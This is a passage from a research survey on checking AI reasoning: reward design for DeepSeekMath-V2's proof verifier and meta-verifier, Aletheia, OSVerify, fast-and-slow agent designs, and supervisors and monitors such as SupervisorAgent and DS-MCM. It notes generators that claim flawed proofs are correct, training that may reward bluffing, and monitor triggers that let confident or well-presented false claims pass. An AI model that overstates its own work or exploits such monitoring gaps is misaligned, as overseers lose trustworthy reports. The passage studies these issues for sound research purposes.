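| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row shows a limit of the design. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. It checks for invented faults, and the score term covers missed ones.

With the meta-verifier in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. More accurate analyses help a generator, which can't improve a proof by fixing faults that don't exist. But the meta-verifier rated the analyses, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Shao and colleagues report no comparable ratings from human experts.

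### Training the generator against both

Before special training, a generator that had to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. This fits what Huang and colleagues had found about self-correction. The team therefore trained the generator to follow each proof, Y, with a self-analysis, Z, in the verifier's format. The reward was

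R = R_format(Y, Z) × (α × R_Y + β × R_Z)

R_Z = R_score(s′, s) × R_meta(Z)

R_format(Y, Z) checks the form of both the proof and the self-analysis. R_Y, also written s, is the verifier's score for the proof. s′ is now the score the generator gives itself. R_meta(Z) is the rating of the self-analysis as criticism. The weights were α = 0.76 for the proof and β = 0.24 for the self-analysis.

If the verifier gives the divisibility proof 0.5 and the generator admits the omission, the reward is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.62. Claiming the proof is perfect would earn 0.50. Filling the gap and then claiming a perfect proof earns 1. For a proof that scores 0, admitting failure earns 0.24 and claiming it is perfect earns 0.

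A false criticism can still lower the generator's reward. Suppose the generator fills the gap and rightly gives itself 1, but the verifier repeats its objection about n = 1 and again gives 0.5. The generator's reward is then 0.50 instead of 1. The formula does not include a meta-verifier check of the verifier's objection at this point, so the generator is protected only indirectly, by the verifier's earlier training, which should have made such objections rare.

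### Labels for harder proofs

As the generator improves, its mistakes get subtler and experts need longer to mark its proofs. But the verifier needs marked examples of just these proofs to keep up. DeepSeek's answer was to spend computation on the labels:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. Each analysis that reports a fault gets m meta-verifications, and it counts as valid if a majority confirm its findings.
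3. If at least k valid analyses share the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score. If no alleged fault survives, the proof gets 1. In all other cases the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose the verifier analyzes the completed divisibility proof eight times, and two of the analyses raise the objection about n = 1. The meta-verifications reject both analyses, so the proof enters the training data with a score of 1. If the verifier repeats the objection in the next round of training, it loses reward.

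Repetition would be much less useful without this filter. If one analysis has a 30% chance of finding a subtle fault, eight independent ones have a 94% chance that at least one finds it. But if each also has a 5% chance of inventing a fault, about a third of all sound proofs will collect at least one false criticism. (Analyses by one model are not really independent, and a fault that it cannot recognise will survive any number of them.)

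This procedure replaced the human markers entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

### Results in competitions

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 combined proof writing and verification in a large search. It started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. It kept the 64 best-scoring proofs, paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported faults, and had the model write a new proof from each pair. The search stopped after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 of its analyses.

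Human experts then marked the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal result. On China's 2024 national olympiad, it solved four of six and got partial credit for another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, it beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal model on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half.

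The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the verifier's analyses, and where the model fell short, it had typically identified the real faults in its own proof. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but that result deserves less weight because DeepSeek's own verifier did the marking. Shao and colleagues report no competition scores for a version trained without the meta-verifier, so its contribution to the model's success is unknown.

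### Aletheia: separate roles, no meta-verifier

Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia also works in natural language. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, which all call a Gemini model. A generator proposes a solution, a verifier judges it and a reviser repairs it. This repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. According to Google DeepMind (2026), solutions that need only minor fixes go to the reviser. No other part checks whether the errors the verifier reports are real.

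Feng and colleagues built the agent this way because they had noticed that a model could recognise flaws it had first overlooked once they separated its final answer from its thinking. They suggest that training may reward models for bluffing, or that a long train of thought may lend misleading support to a wrong conclusion. The second explanation is a reason to hide the reasoning from a checker, at least where the output can be checked without it. Aletheia outperformed the same base model without the three-part arrangement, but the arrangement also added prompts and rounds of revision, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the reasoning.

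The verifier also lets the agent give up. On the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 problems and scored 96% on those. The verifier's approvals were much less reliable on open research questions. From 700 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, Aletheia returned 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these definitively: 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 were valid but answered a misreading of the question, often a trivial one, and 13 correctly answered the intended question. That test used an older and substantially weaker base model, so the contrast overstates the effect of difficulty. But when correct solutions are rare, most of the solutions that even a fairly good verifier approves will be wrong.

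### Who checks the meta-verifier?

If a language model can't be trusted to judge a proof, it isn't obvious why another should be trusted to check that judgement. This is a bigger concern for DeepSeek because the final model writes the proofs, verifies them and can also do the meta-verification. As with the Codex reviewer, the same blind spot could affect all three roles.

The best reply is that the meta-verifier has an easier job. A verifier must search the whole proof to find a fault, but the meta-verifier only has to look in one place to test an alleged fault. For the objection about n = 1, it only has to check that 0 is a multiple of 6. Shao and colleagues assert this difference without measuring it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures it in a different system, OSVerify. One part of OSVerify splits a solution into smaller and smaller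 pieces and proposes faults at every level. The other part judges each proposed fault separately as unreal, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.

The researchers had one fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, judge both whole solutions to research-level problems and single proposed faults in them. They measured how reliably its scores ranked a bad case above a good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on single faults.

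OSVerify was also better at accepting or rejecting whole solutions. With thresholds that rejected at most 5% of valid solutions, a vote among 16 judgements of the whole solution caught 35.9% of the invalid ones, and OSVerify caught 58.0%. On Putnam problems, the vote caught 38.4% and OSVerify caught 70.4%, which rose to 89.6% after training the part that tests the faults. OSVerify makes many more calls to the model, but on the research-level problems it also did better when both methods had the same token budget. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data itself, so the rates would probably be lower in practice. The ranking result doesn't depend on a threshold, and it is the best evidence that a second level of checking can help even when the same model does both.

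The reply works only for alleged faults, because neither OSVerify's second part nor DeepSeek's meta-verifier considers a fault that no analysis mentions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives examples of faults that earlier checks missed. In each of eleven mathematics preprints from OpenAI, OSVerify found a mistake that OpenAI's internal review had overlooked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived correction. OSVerify also found an error in an early draft of a number theory proof after twelve rounds of AI review had found none. Liu helped build OSVerify and write that proof. The examples are also all successes, so they can't show how often OSVerify itself misses an error.

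DeepSeek's chain of checkers ends with human experts, who marked the first proofs, the first analyses and the final competition entries. For proofs too hard or too numerous for experts to mark, the alternative is formal proof checking, which *Turing Agent* (2026) distinguishes from review by a language model. The author, human or machine, writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. Translating research mathematics into such a language takes a lot of work, and people must still judge whether the formal statement means what the original theorem meant. In September 2026 OpenAI released a result on the equations of fluid flow with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines, and Liu reports that mathematicians disputed whether its formal statement had the right meaning.

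## Fast and slow agents: SOFAI, the Talker-Reasoner and SwiftSage

DeepSeekMath-V2 ran 64 analyses on each candidate proof. Doing that at every step would take too much computation for an agent that takes a hundred small actions, and most steps don't need it. Several research teams have therefore given agents a quick component for routine steps and a slower, more careful one for the rest. The designs differ most in what decides when to use the slower component.

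The terms come from psychology. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman divided human thinking into System 1, which is quick, automatic and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and takes effort. People use System 1 to notice that a colleague is upset and System 2 to do a long multiplication. System 1 keeps producing impressions, which System 2 may endorse or overrule, and with practice a skill such as reading can pass from System 2 to System 1. Kahneman was describing human thinking, so his account doesn't establish that a machine with two parts will work better than a machine with one.

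### SOFAI: a separate agent decides

SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", is a general design from IBM Research and several universities. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues proposed it in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021), without experimental results. A fast solver answers every problem first, using past cases, and gives its answer a confidence score. A slow solver reasons through the problem, but runs only if a third component, the metacognitive agent, calls it. The solvers need not be language models. *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023) applied SOFAI to planning problems and used Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, for the classical ones.

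The metacognitive agent works through three tests, with the cheap ones first:

1. If there isn't enough time or memory to consider the matter further, it adopts the fast answer.
2. If the fast solver's confidence is high enough for the reward at stake, it adopts the fast answer.
3. Otherwise it estimates what each solver would achieve, and calls the slow one only if

E_slow − c × E_fast > cost of the slow solver

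E_slow is the expected reward from the slow solver, based on past performance on the task. E_fast is the immediate and future reward that similar actions have brought before, and c is the fast solver's confidence. Suppose E_slow is 10, E_fast is 9 and the slow solver's cost is 2. At a confidence of 0.9, the expected gain is 1.9, which is less than the cost, so the fast answer stands. At 0.6, the gain is 4.6, so the slow solver runs.

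Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, built a version of SOFAI that crosses a 9 × 9 grid while avoiding penalties for certain moves, squares and colours. The metacognitive agent chooses between the fast and slow solvers at every move. It considers the slow solver if the system has little experience of the current square, if the route is going worse than usual, or if the fast solver's confidence is low. It then divides the time the slow solver is expected to take by the time remaining, so slow thinking becomes harder to justify as the deadline approaches. If the slow solver has rarely worked on that square, the agent has little basis for an estimate and chooses between the two solvers at random.

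The system at first relied mostly on the slow solver, then shifted to the fast one as it gained experience. Ganapini and colleagues report better rewards and shorter decision times overall. They also report that its routes resembled human ones, but this evidence is weaker because they judged resemblance against a mathematical model of human choice that the slow solver also uses.

In both versions the metacognitive agent estimates whether a second attempt is worth the resources it would use, rather than looking for faults in the first answer. If the fast solver is wrong but very confident, its error can pass the second test, so the design depends on how well the solver's confidence matches its accuracy.

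### Deciding from the question alone

A system could avoid a wasted first attempt by judging a question's difficulty in advance. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) tested this with a component called the MetaController. A language model labels each question fast or slow, and the same model then answers it. It answers fast questions directly, but for slow ones it is prompted to plan, monitor its working and evaluate the result, a cycle taken from the psychologist Ann Brown.

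The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two small models when every question took the fast path, when every question took the slow path, and when the MetaController chose the path.

| Model and test | All fast | All slow | MetaController |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, finding and correcting errors (CorrectBench) | 52.91 | 68.14 | 57.34 |
| Llama 3 8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 80.71 | 69.55 | 69.55 |
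| Qwen3 8B, predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 55.50 | 55.88 | 57.88 |
| Qwen3 8B, writing short programs (MBPP) | 74.94 | 79.39 | 75.88 |

For Qwen, choosing a path for each question improved the CRUXEval-O score by two points over using either path for every question. For Llama on CorrectBench, the MetaController kept less than a third of the slow path's advantage. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that it classified questions by surface features and treated short ones as easy, even when they were logically dense. It could not switch a question to the slow path after sending it down the fast one.

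The school mathematics result looks like a different failure. The score with the MetaController equals the all-slow score, which suggests that the controller sent nearly every question to the slow path, although the fast path scored 11 points higher. Even judging difficulty perfectly wouldn't have helped, because the controller had to select the method that this model was better at.

Elenjical and colleagues propose that future versions write a partial draft first, or switch to slow thinking when the model becomes uncertain. Either change would bring the design closer to SOFAI, which makes an attempt before deciding whether to use slow thinking.

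### The Talker-Reasoner: the slow agent's notes decide

*Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two agents that work in parallel to avoid long pauses in conversation. The Talker converses with the user. The Reasoner plans, calls tools such as search, and writes its beliefs about the user to a shared memory. The Talker normally replies at once, using the latest beliefs in that memory, though these may be out of date.

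The test case is a sleep coach in which both agents run on the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The Reasoner stores its beliefs in a structured record with fields for the user's sleep concern, goals, habits, barriers and sleeping environment. The record also includes the coaching phase, which can be understanding the problem, setting goals or planning. The Talker waits for the Reasoner only when the recorded phase is planning.

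In the published example, a user asks for help creating a relaxing bedtime environment. The phase stored in memory is "understanding", so the Talker replies immediately and asks what might be disturbing the user's sleep. This works well because a sensible follow-up question needs no plan. The user then mentions noise and light and asks for a plan to deal with both. The stored phase is still "understanding", so the Talker writes its own plan without waiting for the Reasoner, giving generic advice about curtains, earplugs and white noise.

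Christakopoulou and colleagues call this failure a "snap judgement Talker". The user replies that the advice is useful but asks for a more step-by-step approach, with resources. By now the record has been updated to "planning". The Talker waits for the Reasoner's answer and then passes it on, including links to videos.

The waiting rule is supposed to prevent snap judgements, but it depends on a field that the Reasoner fills in. When a user first asks for a plan, the Reasoner hasn't yet recorded the change of phase, so the Talker has no instruction to wait. The rule may therefore take effect only on later turns. Christakopoulou and colleagues say that the Talker would ideally recognise from the user's request that it needs the Reasoner, but they leave this to future work.

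The example also doesn't clearly show that the slow answer was better. The first step of the Reasoner's plan was a calming colour palette, although the recorded concern was noise and light. The suggestion was somewhat relevant, because the user had also asked about a serene atmosphere, but it did little about the original complaint. The evaluation consists of examples like this one, with no measurements of speed or quality.

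### SwiftSage: fixed rules decide

SwiftSage has been tested much more thoroughly. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023) evaluated it in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation where an agent does school science experiments such as boiling a substance or building a circuit. ScienceWorld has 30 types of task, and the agent scores up to 100 on each, with credit for intermediate steps.

Swift, the fast component, is a small language model with 770 million parameters. It learned to imitate a program that could already solve the tasks. The program's records contained only correct actions along short routes, so Swift had little chance to learn how to recover from a mistake. If the stove is broken, for example, Swift tends to keep trying to turn it on.

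Sage, the slow component, is a large model such as GPT-4. It takes over under any of four conditions:

- Swift has gone five steps without gaining any points.
- Swift proposes an action that the simulation doesn't allow.
- Swift proposes a critical action, such as giving the final answer.
- The simulation's response suggests that something unexpected has happened.

Ordinary code, rather than a model, checks whether these conditions hold, for instance by searching the response for phrases like "No known action". Sage then answers five questions in one go: which objects the task needs, which are still missing, what the subgoals are, which of them to pursue now, and whether the agent has made mistakes it needs to fix. Another prompt turns the answers into a list of actions, typically about five. Swift resumes when the list runs out.

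With GPT-4 as Sage, the system averaged 84.68 points, compared with 49.22 for Swift alone. ReAct, a method that calls GPT-4 before every action, averaged 36.43 and used 1,971 tokens per action to SwiftSage's 757. (The comparison with ReAct flatters SwiftSage somewhat. Swift had trained on thousands of actions from the same types of task, while ReAct's prompt contained one or two worked examples.)

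The slow component has to be good enough to justify its interruptions. With GPT-3.5 as Sage, SwiftSage averaged 62.22 overall, still well above Swift alone. But on short tasks it averaged 72.81, compared with 78.68 for Swift alone. On the task of finding a plant, adding GPT-3.5 lowered the score from 94.4 to 58.3. With GPT-4 as Sage, SwiftSage averaged 92.22 on short tasks, so interruptions alone don't explain the lower scores with GPT-3.5.

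The first condition also uses information that most agents lack. ScienceWorld reports the score after every action, so the code can detect when progress has stopped. An agent fixing software or searching the web usually gets no such score.

### A check on every action and a rationed critic

*Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira, 2026) adds two modules to a reproduction of SwiftSage. One stores episodes from earlier runs and retrieves them when the agent fails or plans. The other, a self-reflection module, combines a validity check with a critic.

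The validity check uses a set of rules to screen every action just before it reaches the simulation, whether the action came from Swift, Sage or the critic. If an action is not on the simulation's list of currently valid actions, the check corrects a minor mismatch, such as a small difference in wording, or discards the action. It can't assess whether a valid action is a good idea.

After each step, further rules check for signs of stagnation, such as repeated observations, actions without effect, or wandering between rooms. The system can call the critic only when these rules detect stagnation. The critic reads the task, the recent steps and a report of what has gone wrong, then proposes up to five corrective actions, which also go through the validity check. The main version allows three critic calls per run, with a minimum gap between them. The critic and Sage run on the same model, Qwen2.5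 with 7 billion parameters.

| Version | Average score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced SwiftSage | 51.67 | 23.99% |
| With memory | 53.83 | 26.94% |
| With self-reflection module | 64.33 | 41.33% |
| With both | 64.62 | 43.17% |

Nearly all the improvement came with the self-reflection module, but it was uneven. On tasks of medium length, the average score rose by about three points and the completion rate didn't change. With the module, a typical run contained about 20 discarded actions and 1.35 critic calls, and calls to the slow components fell from 24.6 per run to 15.7. Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira conclude that the module helped mainly by stopping invalid actions before they used up a step. This is plausible, but they didn't test the validity check without the critic, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

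When they made the critic more active by raising its limit from three calls to six, the average fell from 64.33 to 52.95, barely above the version without the module. They call the critic rarely because it can interrupt a run that was going well, or replace a good local choice with needless deliberation. They also cite Huang and colleagues' finding that self-correction without reliable feedback can make answers worse.

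The drop is surprisingly large. A higher limit can only change runs that would have used all three of their original calls. The logs record an average of 0.67 effective critic calls per run on short tasks, so at most about 22% of those runs can have made three. To produce the 18.8-point fall in the short-task average, the affected runs would have had to lose an average of at least 84 points. Unless many calls went uncounted, random variation or some other difference between the two set-ups probably accounts for part of the drop. The experiment supports a limit on critic calls, but one comparison isn't enough to measure how much harm extra calls do.

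### Where the slow system checks the fast one

In most of these designs, the slow system takes over hard cases and doesn't check the fast system's work. SOFAI's slow solver works out its own answer. The Talker passes on the Reasoner's plan, but neither corrects the snap judgement already sent to the user. When Swift proposes a critical action, the code discards it, and Sage plans from the current situation without assessing the proposal.

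Sage does some checking through its question about past mistakes, for which it reads the history of Swift's actions and their results. But Swift has already carried out those actions, and Sage runs only when one of the four conditions is met. A wrong action that is valid, earns points and produces no strange response does not trigger Sage. The critic in the 2026 extension has the same limitation, since it runs only after the agent stalls. The validity check examines every action beforehand, but it is the fastest part of the system and involves no deliberation.

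Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DualSpec*, describe a design where a large model does check each step. Their agent researches questions on the web. Lightweight methods draft its next action, and before the agent carries it out, a large model reads the recent steps and the draft and answers yes or no to whether the run is making progress. The prompt tells this critic to reject repeated searches, vague queries and answers that the retrieved pages don't support. The system turns its probabilities for the two answers into a score:

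score = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If the score is below a threshold chosen to reject about 20% of drafts, the large model redoes the step with full reasoning. The complete system ran 1.33 to 3.28 times as fast as the large model reasoning at every step, with comparable accuracy.

The critic uses little compute because it gives a one-word verdict without writing out its reasoning, so even this check is fast by Kahneman's standard. The repair is the slow part. Higher scores were associated with runs that ended in correct answers, but Zhong and colleagues don't report recall or a false-positive rate for individual steps.

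Designers can also split the checker itself into a fast and a slow stage, as in the two-stage classifier of Claude Code's auto mode and the two monitors in the deep-search system mentioned earlier.

### Does the analogy explain more than "use a cheap model first"?

Trying a method that needs little computation first, and a more demanding one if it fails, is an old idea that doesn't depend on psychology. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues argue that SOFAI differs from ordinary algorithm selection, where a program picks the most suitable solver for each problem, because of the distinct character of its two kinds of solver and the way the metacognitive agent controls them. But the analogy with fast and slow human thinking is explanatory only if it leads to predictions that the older idea doesn't.

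One possible difference between Kahneman's account and a rule of trying the fast solver first is learning. His account suggests that the fast system should gradually take over familiar work from the slow one, as it did in SOFAI's grid experiment. However, SOFAI's fast solver chose its moves from stored records of past routes, and any system that saves results for reuse would show a similar shift. SwiftSage has no such transfer because Swift's training ends before the tests begin, so Swift doesn't learn from Sage's solutions, such as its workaround for a broken stove.

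DualSpec offers a better argument for the analogy because it separates two ways to reduce computation. A designer can use a smaller model, or keep the large one and skip its reasoning. Zhong and colleagues tried both for the agent's two main actions, writing a search query and choosing a page to visit. When the large model used full reasoning, the agent correctly answered 63.11% of the questions in a research benchmark.

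| Cheap method | Used for searches | Used for page visits |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with reasoning | 63.11% | 56.31% |
| Large model without reasoning | 57.28% | 64.08% |

Zhong and colleagues call searching a System 2 task and visiting a System 1 task. The rule "use a cheap model first" wouldn't have predicted this pattern, although the benchmark has only 103 questions, so the gaps amount to just six to eight answers. They also explain the pattern without these labels. Many queries could be reasonable, so reasoning helps to narrow them down, while a list of search results leaves fewer choices. In support, they found that the model's uncertainty was higher for searches and fell further when the model reasoned.

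The labels also mean different things in different systems, so an engineer told to add a System 1 wouldn't know what kind to build. System 1 is a small trained model in SwiftSage and a large model that skips its reasoning in DualSpec. In the sleep coach, System 1 and System 2 are the same model with different instructions.

The analogy can also mislead if it suggests that deliberation generally corrects intuition. SOFAI's designers state that slow solvers aren't always better. GPT-3.5 lowered Swift's scores on short tasks, and Llama did worse at school mathematics when it followed a careful procedure. The results of these experiments depended on whether the slow component was better at the particular task and whether the trigger called it at the right time. Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira claim only that the two systems are a useful "engineering abstraction", not that the machine thinks as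 people do.

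## Supervisors over agents at work: SupervisorAgent and layered monitoring in deep search

A manager agent might give a question to a search agent and read only its report. If the report contains an invented date, the manager has little reason to doubt it. It may pass the date to a third agent or save it in a shared memory, where other agents can reason correctly from it and still reach wrong conclusions. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each agent separately isn't enough, because some failures arise between components that all work as designed.

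Mert Cemri and colleagues at Berkeley studied such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Their data now cover 1,642 recorded runs from seven systems, with 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. Verification failures include runs that ended too early and runs where the final check was missing, incomplete or wrong. They make up between a fifth and a quarter of all failures, depending on the version of the paper. *Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed rules for checking handoffs between agents, warns against mixing figures from different versions. The share probably understates how many failures better checking could catch, since some failures counted as design faults would have been caught by a good check.

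A language model labelled the runs, and such labels are incomplete. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label what it calls implicit failures in 1,828 runs, 1,048 of them from the Cemri data. Two people audited 45 runs and found 21 failures that the model had missed. Only five of the 21 were found by both people.

### What wakes SupervisorAgent

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, describe SupervisorAgent, which intercepts every step that any agent in a system takes. A step includes the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, the results and any error message. As in SwiftSage, ordinary code screens each step and decides whether to call the supervisor. It tests four conditions in order and stops at the first one that holds:

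1. A sub-agent has delivered its final report.
2. The step produced an error.
3. The agent's last five tool calls were identical, or it has reached a routine check, which comes every eight steps.
4. The result is longer than 3,000 characters.

These settings are for GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on questions requiring web browsing and other tools. If a step meets none of the conditions, it proceeds without review.

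After an error, the supervisor receives

W = (N, Q_g, Q_l, T_l, S)

where N is the agent's name, Q_g the overall task, Q_l the agent's own part of it, T_l its recent actions and S a summary of the latest step, including the agent's thinking. For a suspected inefficiency it also gets the record of what all the agents have done. The condition that triggered the review limits what the supervisor may do:

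| Trigger | Permitted interventions |
|---|---|
| Error | Replace the result, add advice, or send another agent to verify a fact |
| Possible inefficiency | Approve the agent's course, or add advice |
| Long result | Replace it with a shorter version |
| Sub-agent's report | Replace it with a direct answer to the manager's request |

The supervisor adds advice to the end of a result without changing the rest. When it replaces a result, it removes the original from the agent's context and adds a note that it has made the change.

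The supervisor can order a fact check only after an explicit error, so an invented date, which produces no error message, would not trigger one. The supervisor reads every sub-agent's report, but it is instructed to condense the report, not question it. The paper uses a false claim passing from one agent to the next as its example of why supervision is needed, yet a well-presented false claim would mostly get through. Lin and colleagues concede that strong models may make logical errors too subtle for the filter to catch.

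### One long report on its way to the manager

One GAIA question includes a photograph of dogs in harnesses. The task is to find which meat appears in a story added to the harness maker's website on 8 December 2022. In the supervised run, a search agent started paging through the 82-page blog of a company called Ruffwear. The filter flagged this as possible inefficiency, and the supervisor told the agent to search for the date instead. When the filter flagged the agent again, the supervisor let it continue. The supervisor also shortened eight long results. For each one, it received only the text, not the task, and had instructions to keep anything that might be useful for any purpose.

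The search agent then delivered a report of 47,902 characters. The filter recognised it as a final report, so this time the supervisor saw the manager's request and the overall task. It wrote a 1,438-character replacement containing the story's title, author, date and address, a quotation, and the answer, bacon. The manager received only this version, which was 3% as long as the original. A supervisor that rewrites results can introduce its own errors into other agents' context. If this one had misquoted the story, the manager would have had no original to compare it with.

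The supervised run took 43% fewer steps than the unsupervised one and used over 70% fewer tokens. The unsupervised agents never found an answer because they searched the website of the wrong brand, RC Pets. Three search agents in turn worked from that mistake, which illustrates how an error spreads. But the log of the supervised run doesn't show the supervisor correcting the brand, so the agents may have identified it correctly on their own that time.

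### Success and token use

Lin and colleagues added SupervisorAgent to Smolagent, an open-source agent framework. The agents and the supervisor all used GPT-4.1 on GAIA and Qwen3-32B on the other benchmarks. The token figures include the tokens used by the supervisor.

| Benchmark | Score without supervisor | Score with supervisor | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 50.91 | 50.91 | −29.7% |
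| GSM-Hard (school mathematics with larger numbers) | 74.33 | 75.50 | −8.9% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30.00 | 36.67 | −18.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 92.07 | 92.68 | −23.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 85.68 | 84.43 | −6.6% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 81.08 | 79.80 | −5.6% |

The supervisor consistently saves tokens, but there is little sign that it improves answers. The gain on AIME is two problems out of 30, and on HumanEval it is one out of 164. On GAIA, the percentages correspond to 84 correct answers out of 165 both with and without supervision. The supervised system got two fewer right at the middle level of difficulty and two more at the hardest.

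How many tokens a supervisor can save depends on how many the system wasted before. Smolagent used about 528,000 tokens per GAIA question, while AWorld, another multi-agent system, answered 60% of the questions correctly with about 128,000. AWorld already has a checker, called Guard, which Lin and colleagues replaced with SupervisorAgent in a test on 30 token-heavy questions. AWorld solved 7 with no checker, 9 with Guard and 11 with SupervisorAgent. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* reports that AWorld used 36.5% fewer tokens with SupervisorAgent than with Guard. The supervised version still used 45% more tokens than AWorld without a checker.

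### Trimming or correcting?

To find out what each kind of intervention contributes, Lin and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran GAIA again.

| Version | Correct answers | Token saving |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 50.91% | – |
| Full SupervisorAgent | 50.91% | 29.7% |
| Without error correction | 47.88% | 32.9% |
| Without advice on inefficiency | 48.48% | 31.1% |
| Without trimming | 49.70% | 16.0% |

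Without trimming, the token saving falls from 29.7% to 16.0%, so trimming accounts for a little under half of it. The rest must come from correction and advice, the only functions left in that version. But removing either one while keeping trimming made the saving slightly larger, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes, though testing a version that only trimmed would have helped.

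Lin and colleagues conclude that correction and advice protect the success rate, because removing either lowers it the most. But no version did better than the system without a supervisor. The version with correction and advice but no trimming answered 82 questions correctly, two fewer than the system without a supervisor. Perhaps trimming loses some answers and correction recovers them. Lin and colleagues suspect that excessive compression caused small losses on some benchmarks, and they found that apparent clutter, such as a web page's structure or a sign that text has been cut off, can be useful to an agent. On the 30 token-heavy questions, removing correction or advice lowered the number of correct answers from 14 to 12, the same as without a supervisor, while removing trimming made no difference. This is consistent with their conclusion, but the difference is only two questions.

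The supervisor used about 57,000 tokens per GAIA question, 15% of the supervised system's total. It also increased the average time per question by 37%, from 234 to 321 seconds. With the supervisor on but trimming off, the average was 236 seconds, so nearly all the delay came from trimming, presumably because a model has to write out the shortened text before the agent can continue.

### Confidence that doesn't match the evidence

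DS-MCM, the deep-search system by Sun and colleagues, supervises a single web-search agent and looks for problems that produce no error message. Its fast monitor calls the slow one when the agent's confidence doesn't fit the evidence.

After each search, the fast monitor takes the top five documents and groups those with similar meanings. If p_i is the share of the evidence in group i, the *searching entropy* is

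SE = −Σ p_i × log p_i

For five equally weighted documents, the entropy is 0 when all fall into one group, 0.67 when they split three to two, and 1.61 when each forms its own group.

The agent's own uncertainty, its *reasoning entropy* (RE), comes from the probabilities that the model gives to its most likely next tokens. The monitor applies the same formula to those probabilities at each position in the written reasoning, then averages the results. Using steps from successful earlier runs, Sun and colleagues fitted a line that predicts how uncertain the agent should be:

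expected RE = a × SE + b

The monitor raises an alarm when

|RE − expected RE| > 2σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences in the successful runs.

Suppose a is 0.2, b is 0.3 and σ is 0.1 (invented values). If five documents split three to two, the expected reasoning entropy is about 0.43. An agent with an entropy of 0.20 sets off the alarm, because that is suspiciously low when the documents disagree. If all five documents agree, the expected value is 0.30 and the same agent passes. An agent at 0.55 would set off the alarm when the documents agree, but not when all five differ, because that much disagreement justifies its uncertainty.

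If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 5% of the steps in successful runs will cause an alarm. That is tolerable because an alarm only starts the slow monitor, which may find nothing wrong. Missed errors are more serious. Five pages that repeat the same false claim have a searching entropy of 0, so an agent that confidently believes them looks normal. Grouping by meaning may also group together two pages that differ only in a crucial date.

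### Advice from earlier runs

The slow monitor judges the suspicious step using records from 500 earlier runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark for web-browsing agents. These runs included none of the test questions. GPT-5.2 wrote a short note on each step, describing what the agent did well if the run had succeeded, or what went wrong and how to improve if it had failed. This labelling is crude because a sensible step in a failed run also counts as a failure.

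When the alarm goes off, the system retrieves the most similar past steps, two from successful runs and two from failed ones. A critic, Qwen3-30B, reads the notes on these four steps along with the current step. It decides whether the agent has made an error and, if so, writes a suggestion that the agent sees before its next step. Unlike SupervisorAgent, this critic can only advise, and it does not remove any of the agent's evidence.

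Sun and colleagues tested DS-MCM with two specialised search agents, Tongyi DeepResearch and MiroThinker, and with the general model Qwen3-30B. They also tested an ordinary critic that reviewed every step without the entropy comparison or the records. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers for the agent alone, with the ordinary critic, and with DS-MCM.

| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | MiroThinker | Qwen3-30B |
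|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 51 / 55 / 62 | 21 / 24 / 26 | 5 / 22 / 29 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 38 / 42 / 45 | 31 / 30 / 34 | 21 / 27 / 35 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 69 / 68 / 74 | 62 / 64 / 68 | 42 / 47 / 53 |
| GAIA | 70.1 / 69.3 / 71.7 | 63.8 / 63.0 / 69.3 | 40.9 / 43.3 / 47.2 |
| Average | 57.0 / 58.6 / 63.2 | 44.5 / 45.2 / 49.3 | 27.2 / 34.8 / 41.1 |

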